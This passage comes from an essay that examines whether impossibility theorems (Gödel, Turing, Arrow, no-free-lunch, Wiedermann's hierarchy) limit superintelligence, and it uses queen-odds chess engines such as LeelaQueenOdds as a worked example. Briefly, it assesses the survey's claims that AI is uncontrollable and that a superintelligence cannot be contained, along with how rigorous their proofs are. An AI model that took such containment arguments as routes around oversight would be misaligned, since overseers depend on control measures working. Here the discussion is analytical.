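- Whether the group prefers A to B depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

With three or more candidates, no voting rule has all four properties. Asking for one that does is therefore contradictory, like asking for a shapeless cube, although it took a theorem to show the contradiction. A superintelligence could not design such a rule, but it might give useful advice on which property a particular country could best do without.

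Brcic and Yampolskiy also record whether each result has been proved. The theorems of Gödel, Turing, Rice and Arrow are all secure, but none of them is about AI. Many of the results about advanced AI come with qualifications. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the proof that superhuman AI is unpredictable as not rigorous and question its definition of "superhuman". They mark the proof that AI is uncontrollable similarly and add that it holds "under degenerate conditions". They list the claim that AI cannot be explained as unproved, and describe the proofs of their own three new results as sketches. The main exception is the result that nobody can contain a superintelligence, which they mark as proved. The theorem behind that result is sound, but it applies to the task of judging every possible program.

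Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that some of the theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions, but they still conclude that the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. This conclusion is too strong unless the guarantee has to cover every program. Claude's proofs about software libraries, for example, guarantee properties of particular programs, to the extent that the mathematical model of the machine is accurate.

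### Limits that people share

Another common mistake is to infer that AI will be weak from a theorem that limits people just as much. Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, which the survey includes, could easily be misused this way. It states that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible learning problem is equally likely.

For example, suppose a learner sees two coin tosses and must guess the third, and all eight sequences of three tosses are equally likely. Whatever the first two tosses were, heads and tails are equally likely to come next. Every rule for guessing is therefore right half the time, so a superintelligence can do no better than any other learner.

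The theorem does not rule out an AI that is good at learning in general. If it did, it would also rule out people being better general learners than parrots. The theorem averages over every possible world, and vastly more of those worlds lack any pattern than have one. In the actual world, the sun keeps rising and bread keeps nourishing people, so some learners do much better than others.

An argument that Gödel's or Turing's theorem makes machines inferior to people has the same gap, unless it also shows that the theorem's limits don't apply to people. Lucas and Penrose saw that they had to argue for this, even if their arguments fail.

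The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann gave a more elaborate computability argument against superintelligence in 2012. He modelled minds as systems that interact with the world and change over time in ways that no single program need be able to generate. Such systems can be more powerful than any Turing machine, and they form an infinite hierarchy. Wiedermann placed an upper bound on human-level intelligence at a level of difficulty called Σ₂, which contains questions of the form "Is there an x such that, for every t, something holds?" One example, which even a program with a halting oracle cannot answer for every program p, is whether p runs for ever on some input:

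∃x ∀t (p has not stopped on input x after t steps).

Wiedermann pointed out that the difficulty of some problems at this level grows faster than any computable function. He concluded that even exponential growth in computing power would not be enough to solve them or produce a superintelligence.

The problem lies in the argument's assumptions, not in the mathematics of the hierarchy. Σ₂ is only an upper bound on what people can do, and nobody has shown that people can answer all Σ₂ questions, or even all ordinary halting questions, such as the one about Antihydra. If a machine has to solve every problem in Σ₂ to count as intelligent, people probably do not count either. The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would have to solve problems of a higher order than people can. A machine that designed drugs, wrote software and proved theorems far better than any group of people would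 be superintelligent in Genewein and colleagues' sense, and it could do this while staying at the bottom of Wiedermann's hierarchy.

A shared limit matters when people are already close to it. Heninger and Johnson describe two reasons a superintelligence could have little room to outperform people. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can do it well, as with forecasting the weather months ahead. Using a theorem to make this argument requires comparing the limit with what people can do now. For most paid work, nobody has found a limit near human performance.

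### Whether an engine can give away a queen

It is also easy to mistake a practical handicap for a limit. People who doubt that intelligence could overcome every disadvantage have often used the example of a chess engine that starts without its queen. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which a player who is rated d points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

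points a game, counting a draw as half a point. A typical grandmaster has a rating of about 2500, and the strongest engines have about 3500. If each missing pawn costs an engine 200 points, and a queen is worth ten pawns, an engine without its queen should play like someone rated 1500. A grandmaster should then score about 997 points in 1,000 games.

In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (du Mours, Restrepo and Blass, 2025), a discussion on a computer-chess forum, a player rated 1400 recalled always thinking that a queen "would be enough to win against god". That player had just lost every game to LeelaQueenOdds, a version of the free engine Leela Chess Zero trained to play without a queen. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the engine on a computer at home, admitted he had believed much the same. According to the discussion, another grandmaster, Nikita Petrov, played very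 fast games against the engine with the advantage of an extra queen and won 21, drew 15 and lost 79.

The calculation went wrong because it used the rating of an engine built for a different task. An ordinary engine evaluates moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. When it is a queen down, it therefore rates every move as losing, and gives little preference to the moves a person would find hardest to answer. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023 even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 in games with such handicaps. More computation could also worsen an engine's results. In Joshi's test at queen odds, an engine with the usual search method won 35% of its games when it examined 800 positions per move, but 25% when it examined 20,000.

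Joshi's own method stops improving the replies it predicts for the opponent after examining them a set number of times, so the engine keeps expecting the opponent to make mistakes while it searches further for its own moves. Its win rate rose to 58% when it searched 800 positions and 82% when it searched 20,000.

How strong a person has to be to break even with an extra queen depends mostly on the clock. Elsewhere in the forum discussion, Kaufman gave these estimates:

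| Time for each player | Rating needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes, or 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | About 2350 |
| 1 minute plus 1 second a move | About 2550 |
| 1 minute | Close to that of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world |

A grandmaster is therefore the favourite in a five-minute game but usually not in a one-minute game. Individual matches fit this pattern fairly well. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura only drew a match of very fast games despite having an extra queen. Jaan Ehlvest, who was once fifth in the world and is still a strong grandmaster, lost 3–1 in three-minute games, according to a post by Kaufman quoted in Restrepo (2025). Ehlvest blamed the loss mainly on moving too quickly.

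In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a series of fast games in which the engine started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players of fast chess, won by 20 points to 14.

A participant in another forum discussion, *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that games this fast prove nothing because it is too easy to blunder in them. The objection is fair against a claim that the engine could beat a grandmaster in a slow game, and Kaufman also expects the engine's results to get worse with every minute added to the clock. But the original claim is still false, because it said that no engine could give a grandmaster a queen and did not mention a clock.

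At the slow pace of serious tournaments, a grandmaster with an extra queen would almost certainly still beat the engine Leela Chess Zero. The best evidence comes from games with a smaller handicap. In November 2025 the engine played 31 slow games without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. From this, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that the engine without a rook would be an even match for a player rated about 2400, and that a missing queen is about twice as great a handicap as a missing rook. The engine would have to become much stronger to win without its queen against a grandmaster, but it has already improved a great deal since 2023, and nobody has shown where the improvement must stop.

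It would have to stop somewhere if the opponent were perfect, since a position with an extra queen is almost certainly a forced win. Chess also has handicaps that no engine could overcome, even against the weakest opponent. An engine that starts with only its king can never give checkmate, because a king could attack the other king only by moving next to it, which the rules forbid.
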